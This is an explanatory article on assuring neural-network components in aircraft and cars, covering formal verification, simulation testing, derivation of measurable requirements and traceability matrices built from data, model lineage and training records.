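# Assuring machine-learning components: formal verification, requirements traceability and simulation testing

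## Formal verification, simulation testing and traceability: the basic ideas

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. In practice it is nearly always a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program sets by working through examples. Engineers are putting such components into aircraft, cars and other machines whose failure can kill people. Before one of these machines enters service, somebody has to show that the component meets its requirements, and this work is called assurance.

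Much of the evidence comes from two activities. In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. In simulation testing, engineers run the component, or the whole machine, in a computer model of its surroundings and record the failures. Traceability is the bookkeeping that ties the results to the requirements, so that an outsider can find the evidence for each one. (The word "verification" on its own is wider than "formal verification". Safety engineers use it for any check that the builders followed the specification, tests included.)

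### Where the network sits

The neural network is usually a small part of the system. One example is the hypothetical system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own input filter, which rejects abnormal images, and its own network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it. A flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the design falls under level A, the strictest assurance level in aviation.

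A system that has flown has a longer chain of processing steps. The *VLS Project Report* by Daedalean and the FAA describes a visual landing aid in which one network, helped by a conventional tracking program, finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image. A second network reduces a small crop of that image to six numbers describing the runway's geometry. Ordinary code then looks up the runway's width in a database, computes the aircraft's position, smooths the result and sends it to the cockpit display. The developers fix the weights before flight, so the networks do not learn in the air.

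In the flight tests, this system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. On two approaches to an airport absent from the training data, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty estimates were very high, however, and it gave no guidance. Whether a network's error becomes an error of the aircraft therefore depends on the rest of the system.

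When a network's output steers a machine, each output affects the next input, and engineers call the network and machine together a closed loop. An aircraft that follows a wrong estimate moves to a slightly wrong place, and the camera takes its next picture from there. TaxiNet, a network from Boeing's experimental system for following taxiway centrelines, is a much-studied example. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a version in which the steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated sideways position minus 0.44 times the estimated heading, so an error in either estimate directly changes the steering angle. One bad estimate may do no harm if the next ten are good, but a small error that is always in the same direction can carry the aircraft off the centreline.

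### A network made of straight pieces

The networks here are mostly feed-forward, meaning that values pass from input to output through a series of layers without looping back. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming values by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

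Two units are enough to show what follows from this. Let d be an aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the centreline, and let a toy network compute

- h₁ = max(0, d − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, −d − 1)
- y = 2h₂ − 2h₁

where y is a steering angle in degrees, negative to the left. Within a metre of the centreline both units give zero and the wheel stays straight. Further to the right only h₁ is active and y = 2 − 2d. Further to the left only h₂ is active and y = −2 − 2d. The graph of this network is three straight lines joined end to end.

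Every ReLU network has this form, however many layers it has, because feeding one function made of straight pieces into another produces a function that is also made of straight pieces. With more inputs, the pieces become flat-sided regions. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) defines a piecewise-linear network as one whose input domain splits into polyhedra, with the network acting as a linear function on each. Each region corresponds to a pattern of units switched on or off. Two units allow four patterns, but the toy network uses only three because an aircraft cannot be both right and left of the line. Each additional unit doubles the number of possible patterns, and this growth accounts for most of the computation needed for verification. The network in the runway alignment report is tiny by current standards, with 128 pixel values as inputs, layers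 of 16, 8 and 8 units, and two outputs.

### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

A property is a requirement written as mathematics. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the toy network, we might require the steering angle y to lie between −5 and 5 degrees for every d from −3 to 3. On a straight piece the largest and smallest values occur at the ends, so it is enough to compute y at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The results are 4, 0, 0 and −4, which are all within the limits, so the property also holds for the infinitely many positions in between.

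If the property instead required the angle to stay within 3 degrees, it would fail, because the input d = 3 gives an angle of −4 degrees. An input that satisfies the condition on x but breaks the condition on y is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to show that the property does not hold.

Real properties look much the same. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives an example from an aircraft collision-avoidance network that scores each possible manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, then the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. The purpose is to avoid needless manoeuvres when the other aircraft is far away. The property doesn't guarantee this, because it limits only the score for doing nothing, and another manoeuvre could still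 score lower and be chosen. Albarghouthi is among those who think writing the right specification is harder than verifying it, and this example gives that view some support.

The best-studied property is local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's decision. It is popular partly because the inputs it covers are easy to define, for example as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. By contrast, nobody can define the set of all images that contain a cat in terms of pixel values. A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to the given one.

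A verifier can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is inconclusive. The verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are incomplete because they compute a set of outputs somewhat larger than the true set, and this larger set can exceed the property's limit even when the true outputs do not.

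The meanings of "sound" and "complete" vary, so it helps to check how a tool's documentation defines them. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) defines an algorithm as sound if its answers are correct both when it reports that a property holds and when it reports a violation, and as complete if it always terminates. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick check for a report that a property holds, so that report's value as evidence depends on the verifier being sound.

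### Every input, or the inputs somebody tried

Suppose the limit for the toy network is 3.99 degrees. The property is then false, but only in the last 5 millimetres at each end of the range, which together make up one six-hundredth of it. An engineer who tests 100 random positions has about an 85% chance of missing the failure, while the calculation at the ends of the pieces finds it at once.

Both methods run the network on a handful of numbers. Four evaluations amounted to a proof, rather than four samples, because the engineer knew that the network is straight between them. Tests of ordinary software can also amount to a proof if the engineer knows enough about the program. Edsger Dijkstra's maxim was that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists the exceptions. For example, a program may have few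 enough possible inputs to try them all, or its inputs may fall into classes that provably behave alike, so that one test per class is enough. Neither exception covers camera images. Even the runway network's shrunken 128-pixel images have far too many possible values to try.

Test results for that network are an example of a sampled statement. Paul and colleagues report its squared error, averaged over several thousand test images for each lighting condition, as 2.7 under overcast skies and 15.7 at night. These averages are useful because they point to a weakness at night, but they cover only the collected images and put no limit on the error for any new image.

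Sampling has the advantage of needing no mathematical description of the inputs. A simulator can render a wet runway at dusk, pass the image through the network and the controller, move the aircraft, and render the next image, repeating this for thousands of steps. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that work this way, treating the system as a black box and using no knowledge of its internals. More runs without a failure justify more confidence, and statistics can help determine how much, but no number of runs proves that the system avoids failure for every input.

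Proof is also possible in the closed loop, but it requires simplification. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a study of TaxiNet, replaces the aircraft, camera and network with a simplified probabilistic model and seeks guarantees about that model. The main difficulty was modelling the camera and the network. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that, for large vision networks, formal methods cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale, so engineers have to rely on testing instead.

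### Requirements and traces in ordinary software

A requirement states what a system or component must do and gives a criterion for judging whether it does. In conventional safety-critical software, engineers refine requirements in steps, from the whole system down to statements detailed enough to program from. At each step they record which item came from which. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, call such a record a trace. A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the number of the requirement it implements.

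A traceability matrix gathers the traces into a table. Here is one for an imaginary program that warns a pilot when the landing gear is still up:

| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R1: sound a warning below 500 feet if the gear is up | gear_warning | T1 |
| R2: let the pilot silence the warning for 60 seconds | none | none |
| none | adjust_volume | none |

An assessor needs to read the table in both directions, because each reveals a fault that the other misses. Reading from left to right, the assessor finds that R2 has no code, probably because somebody forgot to write it. Reading from right to left, the assessor finds a function that no requirement calls for. Nobody has tested this function because nobody asked for it, so it may be harmless or it may turn the warning down at the wrong moment.

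NASA's *SWE-052* requires two-way traceability. For the more critical classes of software, the links connect requirements to hazards, design, code, verification and known defects. Items without a parent are called "orphans". The project team must decide whether each orphan is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement.

A trace proves very little by itself, because the comment above the function could be wrong. Aravantinos and Diehl regard traces as a practical substitute for a proper argument, because tracing makes engineers think about why each piece of code exists and shows assessors where to look.

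### The question for a learned component

Much of traceability depends on code that a person wrote for a reason. A network has weights instead, and no engineer chose a particular weight to satisfy a particular requirement. Paul and colleagues note that it is not always possible to pick out parts of a network and trace them to requirements. In their example, the lowest-level requirement, where a programmer would expect instructions for the code, is that the training data must include all known variations that can affect the output. The search for orphans also fails, because nobody can identify the weights that produce an unwanted function.

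An assessor can still ask what sort of evidence is possible for each requirement, and in the runway system the answer varies widely. One requirement has the flight management system announce a failure when its three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. This is ordinary code, which engineers can trace and test in the usual way. Another requirement limits how far the estimated position may shift when each pixel changes slightly. This is a property that a verifier has a fair chance of proving around any chosen image, because the network is so small. Accuracy on every daylight image that a real camera might take can only be tested, because no one has a mathematical description of that set. Keeping the aircraft on the runway involves the closed loop, which engineers can test in simulation, or they can prove something about a simplified model of it.

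Engineers can prove some requirements on a learned component and can only test others. They use the word "verified" for both, so someone reading the safety file, perhaps years later, cannot tell from that word which they did. A proof should be recorded with the exact set of inputs it covers, the property proved, and the verifier used. Test results should be recorded with the number of runs, how the testers chose them, and how many failed. If an entry has neither set of details, the assessor cannot yet tell what has been shown.

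## Writing requirements that a learned component can be checked against

"The car must not leave its lane" is a sensible requirement for a car, but an engineer training a neural network can't do much with it. The engineer can measure how often the network finds a lane marking in a labelled image, and somebody has to decide how often is enough. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through every step from a requirement on the car to a measurable one on the network. Their arithmetic has gaps that an assessor is likely to find elsewhere too.

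### From leaving the lane to a score per image

The system in the case study keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway. A network finds lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's sideways position, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 m wide and the lane 3.7 m, so a centred car has 0.95 m to spare on each side. The car travels at a constant 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h.

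The hazard is that the car drifts out of its lane or hits something. The requirement on the system therefore keeps the car's outline inside a safe area, in every condition within the operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of conditions the system is meant to work in, such as road type, weather and speed. The failure probability must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a rate so low that test driving alone cannot demonstrate it. Perception gets a little under half of that budget, and the requirements then descend to the model:

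| Level | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| System | car leaves the safe area | less than 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | sideways error above 0.66 m | no more than 143 consecutive frames, at 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | tracker extrapolates from old detections | no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | at least 0.889 |
| Model | recall: share of real markings found | above 0.910 |
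| Model | precision: share of reported markings that are real | above 0.995 |
| Model | mean squared error of the detected position | below 0.66 m |

The limits on duration exist because one bad frame does little harm. The 0.94 seconds becomes 94 frames later in the derivation, which implies a camera running at 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the vehicle travels about 44 metres.

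Between the perception and model levels, Shahbeigi and colleagues place four requirements on the network as a component, covering position error, false detections, missed markings, and long runs of frames without a detection. Their traceability table links every requirement to its parent and has a column pointing to the paragraph that justifies the link. That column is worth copying because it lets an assessor check the argument for each link, while an ordinary trace only records which requirements are linked.

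### The sentence template

The conventional version of this requirement, written in the widely used EARS style, would be "When lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the tracker." A network that is wrong on every third frame arguably satisfies this. The York template has more slots. The example here fills them with the case study's numbers, except for the confidence level, which is made up.

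| Slot | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Context | On a highway in sunshine, | the part of the ODD where the requirement applies |
| Condition | when lane markings are visible, | nothing new, since EARS has it |
| Metric | the sideways error | a quantity somebody can measure |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | shall not exceed 0.66 m | a threshold for "correct" |
| Input number | for more than 143 consecutive frames, | how many inputs one judgement covers |
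| Probability of failure | except with probability 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, | an admission that the component will sometimes fail, and a budget for it |
| Confidence | with 95% confidence. | how sure the evidence must make us |

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the confidence slot for later work, even though it determines how much test data the requirement calls for. They based their template on the one in FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into logic, and extended it partly because it lacked probabilities. That reason is now weaker, because *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) adds a probability field to FRET's language, with automatic translation, and raises the number of sentence patterns from 160 to 560.

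### Checking the arithmetic

The limit is 94 consecutive frames without a detection. If each frame fails independently with probability p, the probability that 94 in a row fail is p⁹⁴. Setting this equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives p = 0.798, which matches the case study and allows the network to detect nothing in almost four out of five frames. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Successive frames are 31 cm of road apart, so if worn paint causes a miss in one frame, it will probably cause a miss in the next. About 29 metres of worn paint would cover all 94 frames. An assessor should ask for the longest runs of missed frames in recorded drives, since they are hard to infer from the average miss rate.

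Shahbeigi and colleagues allow for correlation between errors over 143 frames. They start from a failure rate p and let it grow by a factor of 1.05 per frame, which gives p < 0.027. They don't print the formula, but we get the same bound if frame i fails with probability p × 1.05ⁱ, counting from zero, and the 143 terms multiply to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. However, the terms pass 1 after about frame 74 and the last is above 27, so they can't all be probabilities. If we cap the terms at 1, the same model allows p = 0.24.

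The permitted error rate p could be as high as 0.86 if frames were fully independent, but no higher than 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ if every error lasted the full 143 frames. It therefore depends almost entirely on how errors cluster. The factor of 1.05 is given without supporting data, so a developer would need a measurement to justify it. Shahbeigi and colleagues do say that systematic failures can persist with certainty, and that developers must remove them because no probability budget can cover them.

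The 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ probability also needs clarifying, because the case study gives neither its unit (per frame or per hour, for example) nor its source. If it applies to each stretch of 143 frames, the hourly probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, since an hour of driving contains about 2,500 stretches. That is about 300 times the perception budget.

An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the required accuracy is 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. The stated reason is that the figure was "balanced against architectural mitigations and offline validation results", with no calculation given. Mitigations can justify a looser number, and an assessor should ask how much each one contributes. Validation results are a worse reason, because a threshold adjusted to fit them partly describes what the network already achieved. The accuracy requirement is also redundant,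 because any network that meets the recall and precision requirements has an accuracy of at least 0.906.

The recall and precision thresholds are derived from the stricter 0.027, combined with the 0.798. Those two constraints alone permit a recall as low as 0.882 and a precision as low as 0.866, so the published thresholds must depend on some further assumption. Meeting the thresholds also does not guarantee an error rate within 0.027. If every case in the test set contains a real marking, a network exactly at both thresholds is wrong in 9.4% of cases. Its error rate falls below 2.7% only when fewer than about 29% of cases contain a real marking. The assessor therefore needs to know the mix of cases in the test set and whether it resembles the mix on the road.

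A more general problem with recall and precision is that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) note in their survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. In the lane example, a false marking closer in than the real one is more dangerous than one farther out, but precision counts them equally.

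The last requirement states its limit on mean squared error in metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 m², the typical (root-mean-square) error can reach 0.81 m, which is more than the perception component is allowed. Keeping the typical error to 0.66 m requires a limit of about 0.44 m². An average can also hide the large errors that the perception requirement is meant to catch. Ninety-nine perfect detections and one that is 8 metres off have a mean squared error of 0.64 m², which is within the 0.66 m² limit. An assessor should ask for limits on large errors and on how long they last.

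All four model requirements cover only the first of several partial operational domains, which are subsets of the ODD such as sunshine or rain. Shahbeigi and colleagues define robustness as meeting the performance requirements in each subset, and they add subsets until the subsets together cover everything in the ODD that affects the network. Results should be reported separately for each subset, because a network can score well on average over a sunny dataset and still fail in rain.

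### The same problem in an aircraft

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a similar derivation that is easier to follow. A network detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and ordinary code confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. The safety assessment allows a missed sign with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Pai treats the images as independent and uses the binomial distribution to calculate that, with a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the probability of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is about a quarter of the allowed probability, and a miss rate of up to 0.124 would still meet the target. The requirement is therefore set at a recall of at least 0.9, which leaves some margin.

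Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement as long as nobody relies on it to verify one. This argument is only partly convincing. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten in all twelve images, perhaps because those signs are faded, and finds the others every time. Its recall is exactly 0.9, but it misses signs 500 times as often as the assessment allows. The method is still sound because Pai also keeps the original limit per taxi operation as a requirement, to be verified on realistic image sequences. The recall figure is then a target for the developers, and a test report that contains only that figure does not show that the safety objective has been met.

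He also calculates that measuring recall takes 26,393 independent images if the chance of the measured rate being off by more than 0.012 is to be kept to one in a thousand. Twelve frames from one approach to one sign are not independent, so they don't count as twelve images.

### Requirements a verifier can use

Each of the four model requirements for lane detection is an average over a collection of labelled images. Engineers can estimate these averages by testing, but they are not properties in the sense of the previous section, so a verifier cannot check them. The common kinds of property are easiest to see on the toy steering network, which outputs a steering angle y (negative to the left) for an aircraft d metres right of the centreline.

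- **If-then output ranges.** For example, if d is at least 2, then y is at most −2. Such rules suit networks whose inputs are physical quantities, because an engineer can say what a distance of two metres ought to lead to.
- **Local robustness.** In symbols, every x′ within a distance ε of one chosen input x gets the same decision as x.
- **Monotonicity.** If one input is larger than another, its output is never smaller (or never larger). The further right the toy aircraft is, the further left the wheel should turn, or at least no further right.
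- **Properties over the whole input space.** Global robustness, for instance, requires that any two inputs close together have outputs close together. The steepest slope in the toy network is 2, so moving the aircraft by 0.1 m changes the angle by at most 0.2 degrees, wherever it is. A classifier can't satisfy the strictest version, because two nearly identical inputs on either side of a decision boundary must get different answers.
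- **Relations between two networks.** After engineers retrain a network or compress it to use less precise numbers, they may want to show that for every input in some set the new outputs differ from the old by no more than a stated amount.

Monotonicity and global robustness compare two runs of the same network, which was awkward to express in VNN-LIB, the standard file format. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the property holds if the verifier can show that no input fits the description. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that users who needed two runs had to merge two copies of the network into a single file before verification, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

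Version 2.0 lets a query name several networks. Leaving out the version line, monotonicity of the toy network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> D[0] B[0]))
```

The two assertions describe a violation, in which the second position is at least as far right as the first but the wheel turns further right. The line `equal-to f` declares that both runs use the same network, so the verifier can reuse results from one run for the other. For a compressed or retrained copy, `isomorphic-to` declares that the networks have the same structure but different weights.

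Queries can also refer to values inside a hidden layer and to networks with several inputs and outputs, such as an image plus its metadata. They state the number type as well. Many verifiers calculate as if the network used exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds. In version 2.0, the person writing the query has to permit this by giving the type as `real`, so later readers can see that the proof ignores rounding.

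Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and different tools accepted different variants of it. This may be why accounts of it conflict. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, say it lacked linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic operations as 2.0. At the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a 2.0 version. The tools handled most of these and fell back on 1.0 files for anything they didn't recognize, so it is worth testing the new features on the chosen verifier before relying on them.

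### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a property

It is hard to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian. A formula that did so would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the network would be unnecessary. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) gives "pedestrian" as an example of a hard-to-specify concept. Engineers use machine learning in large part because such concepts are hard to specify.

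In practice, the definition depends on how people label images, and people are not very consistent at labelling. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Pedestrians may well be easier to label than web pages, but someone still has to decide whether a child on a scooter, or a leg visible behind a van, counts as one. Rahimi proposes building an agreed benchmark of the concepts in a domain and using it to look for gaps in the dataset and the trained model. This can reveal that a dataset has no wheelchair users, but if the dataset does include them, it can't establish that the network recognises them.

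A requirement can use human performance as its standard instead of a definition. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the network's either. They measured visual change on a scale from 0 to 1 and showed images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each, asking whether there was a car. With added frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, so the network's accuracy must not drop within that range. A second requirement is that the network keep its original answers, right or wrong, which can be checked without labels.

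This requirement covers far larger changes than local robustness usually does, and there is a reason for its threshold. But it is relative. In a worked example by Hu and colleagues, a network passes with only one image in three correct, because its accuracy was the same before the brightness changed. The thresholds are also specific to one kind of image, and on a second dataset with lower resolution the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. The experiments covered only the car question. The check uses sampling, so a pass is statistical evidence. A fail also needs careful interpretation. The well-known network ResNet50 failed for image noise with an estimated accuracy loss of 0.45 percentage points and a standard error of 0.61, which means the test could not rule out a loss.

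Another approach is to write the property in terms of concepts. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes its concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. A rule might be that whenever the network answers "truck", the image is more strongly associated with wheels than with ears. The paper builds a map between the network's internal values and CLIP's, and checks the rule through it. This allows a formal check where there was none, but the result depends on CLIP's representation of a wheel and on the fitted map. If either is wrong, the network can pass the check and still break the rule on the road. CLIP is also a learned component, so it needs assurance too.

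Engineers can also require the network's description of a scene to follow logical rules, for example that a traffic light is not red and green at once. *ROAD-R* (2022) adds such requirements to a driving dataset. The best models then available violated them most of the time, while the paper's training method produced models that always comply and also perform better. These rules take little computation to check on every frame, even in service. Passing the checks shows only that the description is consistent, so a network may pass them all while leaving a pedestrian out of an otherwise sensible scene.

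All of these are partial specifications. Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that a partial specification is the best available, with monitoring in service to cover some of what is missing, and that nobody has a good criterion for when one is sufficient. Earlier work, cited in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), recommends writing safety requirements as contracts, in which the component guarantees something only while its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions might be daylight and a minimum height in pixels, and the guarantee a detection rate. An assessor can then at least ask what happens when the assumptions fail. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts the car industry's functional safety standard ISO 26262, calls for the strongest partial specification of behaviour that engineers can write,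 together with a specification of the data for training, validation and testing. Engineers have to use the examples in that data to convey whatever they cannot specify about pedestrians.

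## Building a traceability matrix when there is no code to trace to

If training examples serve as part of the specification, an assessor has to know which examples belong to which requirement. A conventional traceability matrix has a column for code but none for training examples, because its designers expected a programmer to implement each requirement in code.

That expectation is clearest in DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software. Under DO-178C, developers refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements, and write source code from those. Aravantinos and Diehl quote the standard's definition of low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". "Sound a warning below 500 feet if the gear is up" is a high-level requirement. A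 low-level version would also specify how often the program reads the altimeter and what it does when a reading is missing. At level A, the links between system requirements and code must run in both directions. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code that traces to no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

### Why the links break

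The toy steering network looks traceable. Its unit h₁ = max(0, d − 1) switches on only when the aircraft is more than a metre right of the centreline, so an engineer could label it "steer back from the right". But a network with three differently arranged units gives exactly the same steering angle for every d from −3 to 3:

y = 8 + 2 max(0, −d − 1) − 2 max(0, d + 3) − 2 max(0, 1 − d)

In this network, the wheel stays straight near the centreline because the last two terms always add up to −8 there, which cancels the 8 at the front, so no single unit is responsible for going straight. The unit that steers on the right, max(0, d + 3), is on almost everywhere. Both networks meet or break the same requirements over this range, and nothing in training favours the one that an engineer can label.

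Real networks have thousands or millions of such units. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for them, and this applies to the lines of code as well as the weights. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and it would look the same if the network performed a different task.

Ordinary software has a second safeguard, structural coverage. Testers record which parts of the program ran during the tests, because a part that never ran may be there for no good reason. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can reach 100% coverage of a network. Running the toy network once at d = 0 executes every line of it, even though the wheel never moves.

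### What takes the place of low-level requirements

In 2018 Aravantinos and Diehl proposed a replacement for low-level requirements. They argue that if engineers could write such requirements for a function, they could also program it by hand, and that engineers use neural networks where hand programming has failed. The replacement should therefore be whatever gives a training program enough information to produce the network.

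| Ordinary software | Learned component |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture, learning configuration |
| Source code | Inference code and weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test datasets |
| Low-level tests | None |

Inference code is the program that runs the trained network. The learning configuration is everything besides the dataset and the architecture that affects training, such as the loss function, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions. Together, the dataset, architecture and learning configuration should determine the trained network uniquely. An assessor can check this by having the team rerun the training from the record and compare the weights. If the weights differ, the record probably omits something that affected training, although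 parallel hardware can also cause small differences by adding numbers in a different order.

Another way to build the matrix is to treat the trained model itself as the low-level requirements, as *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) does. The paper accepts that a model can't meet the standard's traceability objectives, but the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply at level D, so the missing links don't matter there. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) takes the same approach at level C, where those objectives do apply, and relies on testing to show that the networks comply with the high-level requirements. This reliance on testing means that the test cases must be verified too.

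Treating the model as the low-level requirements has the advantage that code can be traced to it. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) requires that a person reading the generated code be able to trace it back to the exported model, which is realistic because a layer in the model file becomes a recognisable block of code. But nobody can explain the step from high-level requirements to the network, just as nobody can explain the step from data to weights when the network counts as source code. Aravantinos and Diehl's table is preferable because it documents the data.

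### The domain coverage model

A requirement can be too general to justify including a particular piece of data. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in an urban setting and every image in the dataset shows a city, then every image traces to the requirement, and the link gives no reason to include one image rather than another.

Aravantinos and Diehl therefore insert a domain coverage model between the requirement and the data. It divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to a part, and each part to the requirement. For a network fed by sensors, the model will look much like a detailed ODD. Labels may need the same treatment. For example, if the network reports where pedestrians are, the dataset should cover the range of positions.

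The right level of detail depends on the data. A part is too broad if it contains too many images to explain why any of them is there, and too narrow if it matches so few that the team will never fill it. Aravantinos and Diehl don't say how many images are too many. The team may adjust the parts after collecting the data, which is unusual for something that works like a requirement. Writing the parts down also exposes disagreements, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

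### Tracing trial and error

Architectures, learning configurations and weights are harder to justify than data. Aravantinos and Diehl do it by tracing the engineers' decisions. They reject the option of having the training program link each weight to the examples that influenced it most, because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron. Engineers try an architecture, test it and try another, so the only justification they can give for a version is that it did better than the one before. The team keeps every version, links it to its predecessor, and records the scores of both on one agreed metric. The metric should suit the function; for example, it might penalize mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not the reverse. If the metric changes, the team has to recheck the whole chain of versions.

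The scheme is easy to cheat, as Aravantinos and Diehl admit. A developer can hand over the last version and claim that it was the first attempt. Requiring every chain to start from a catalogue of simple networks would not help much, because the developer could still leave out everything in between. Limiting each step to one added layer would prevent this, but some networks do well only once they have many layers. Developers also now commonly start from a network that somebody else trained for another purpose, in which case the early versions have no connection to the requirement.

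If the team records the chain honestly, it also shows how many attempts they made. Suppose engineers try 100 variants that are each correct 90% of the time, and score each on a separate set of 1,000 images. The best will score about 92.4% by luck alone. The effect is smaller on a shared set of images, since the variants tend to fail on the same ones. Teams therefore keep a test set that they use only once, after the last attempt, and an assessor should ask for the date of every run on it.

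### From traces to lineage

More recent work emphasizes lineage, the record of which raw data, processing steps and training run produced a given model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats data requirements, such as those for sources, access rights, freshness and quality thresholds, as obligations that a team can test on its data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the examples. "Every recording states the flight phase" would be one such requirement, and it can have its own row in the matrix. For systems built on large language models, the paper describes teams that write their requirements directly as reference datasets and scoring rules, which they run throughout the system's life. The link from requirement to test can't go missing because both are the same file, but an omission in that file is harder to notice because there is no separate requirement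 to compare it with.

Aviation is moving the same way. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, under which developers document the whole pipeline from raw data to deployed model, so that auditors can trace the cause of an anomaly and match the delivered model to a known dataset and training setup. A joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, extends this approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first release in mid-2026, covering only levels C and D, while Zietsman gives a target of December 2026. Zietsman says the standard replaces code traceability with data and model lineage, and completeness of requirements with completeness of the ODD.

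The FAA has doubts about this emphasis on process and would rather evaluate the deployed model. It expects applicants to write requirements on six characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. A matrix with lineage on one side and results on the other can serve both regulators. Checking it against the FAA's list is a quick way to find missing rows.

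### The procedure

1. Give every item a permanent identifier. NASA's handbook recommends numbers that show where a requirement sits in the hierarchy, a single row per requirement with all its parents, and a named person to maintain the table. For data and model files, also record a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. Split the ODD into cells, the parts of the domain coverage model, and count the data in each. This works only if the recordings carry the necessary details. In a case study of an aircraft system that identifies vehicles, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, found that some of the metadata lacked lighting or weather, so nobody could sort those images into cells for night or rain.
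3. Link each requirement to the cells where it applies, to the slice of data for each cell, to the learning configuration, and to the hash of the trained model. Write down the reason for each link.
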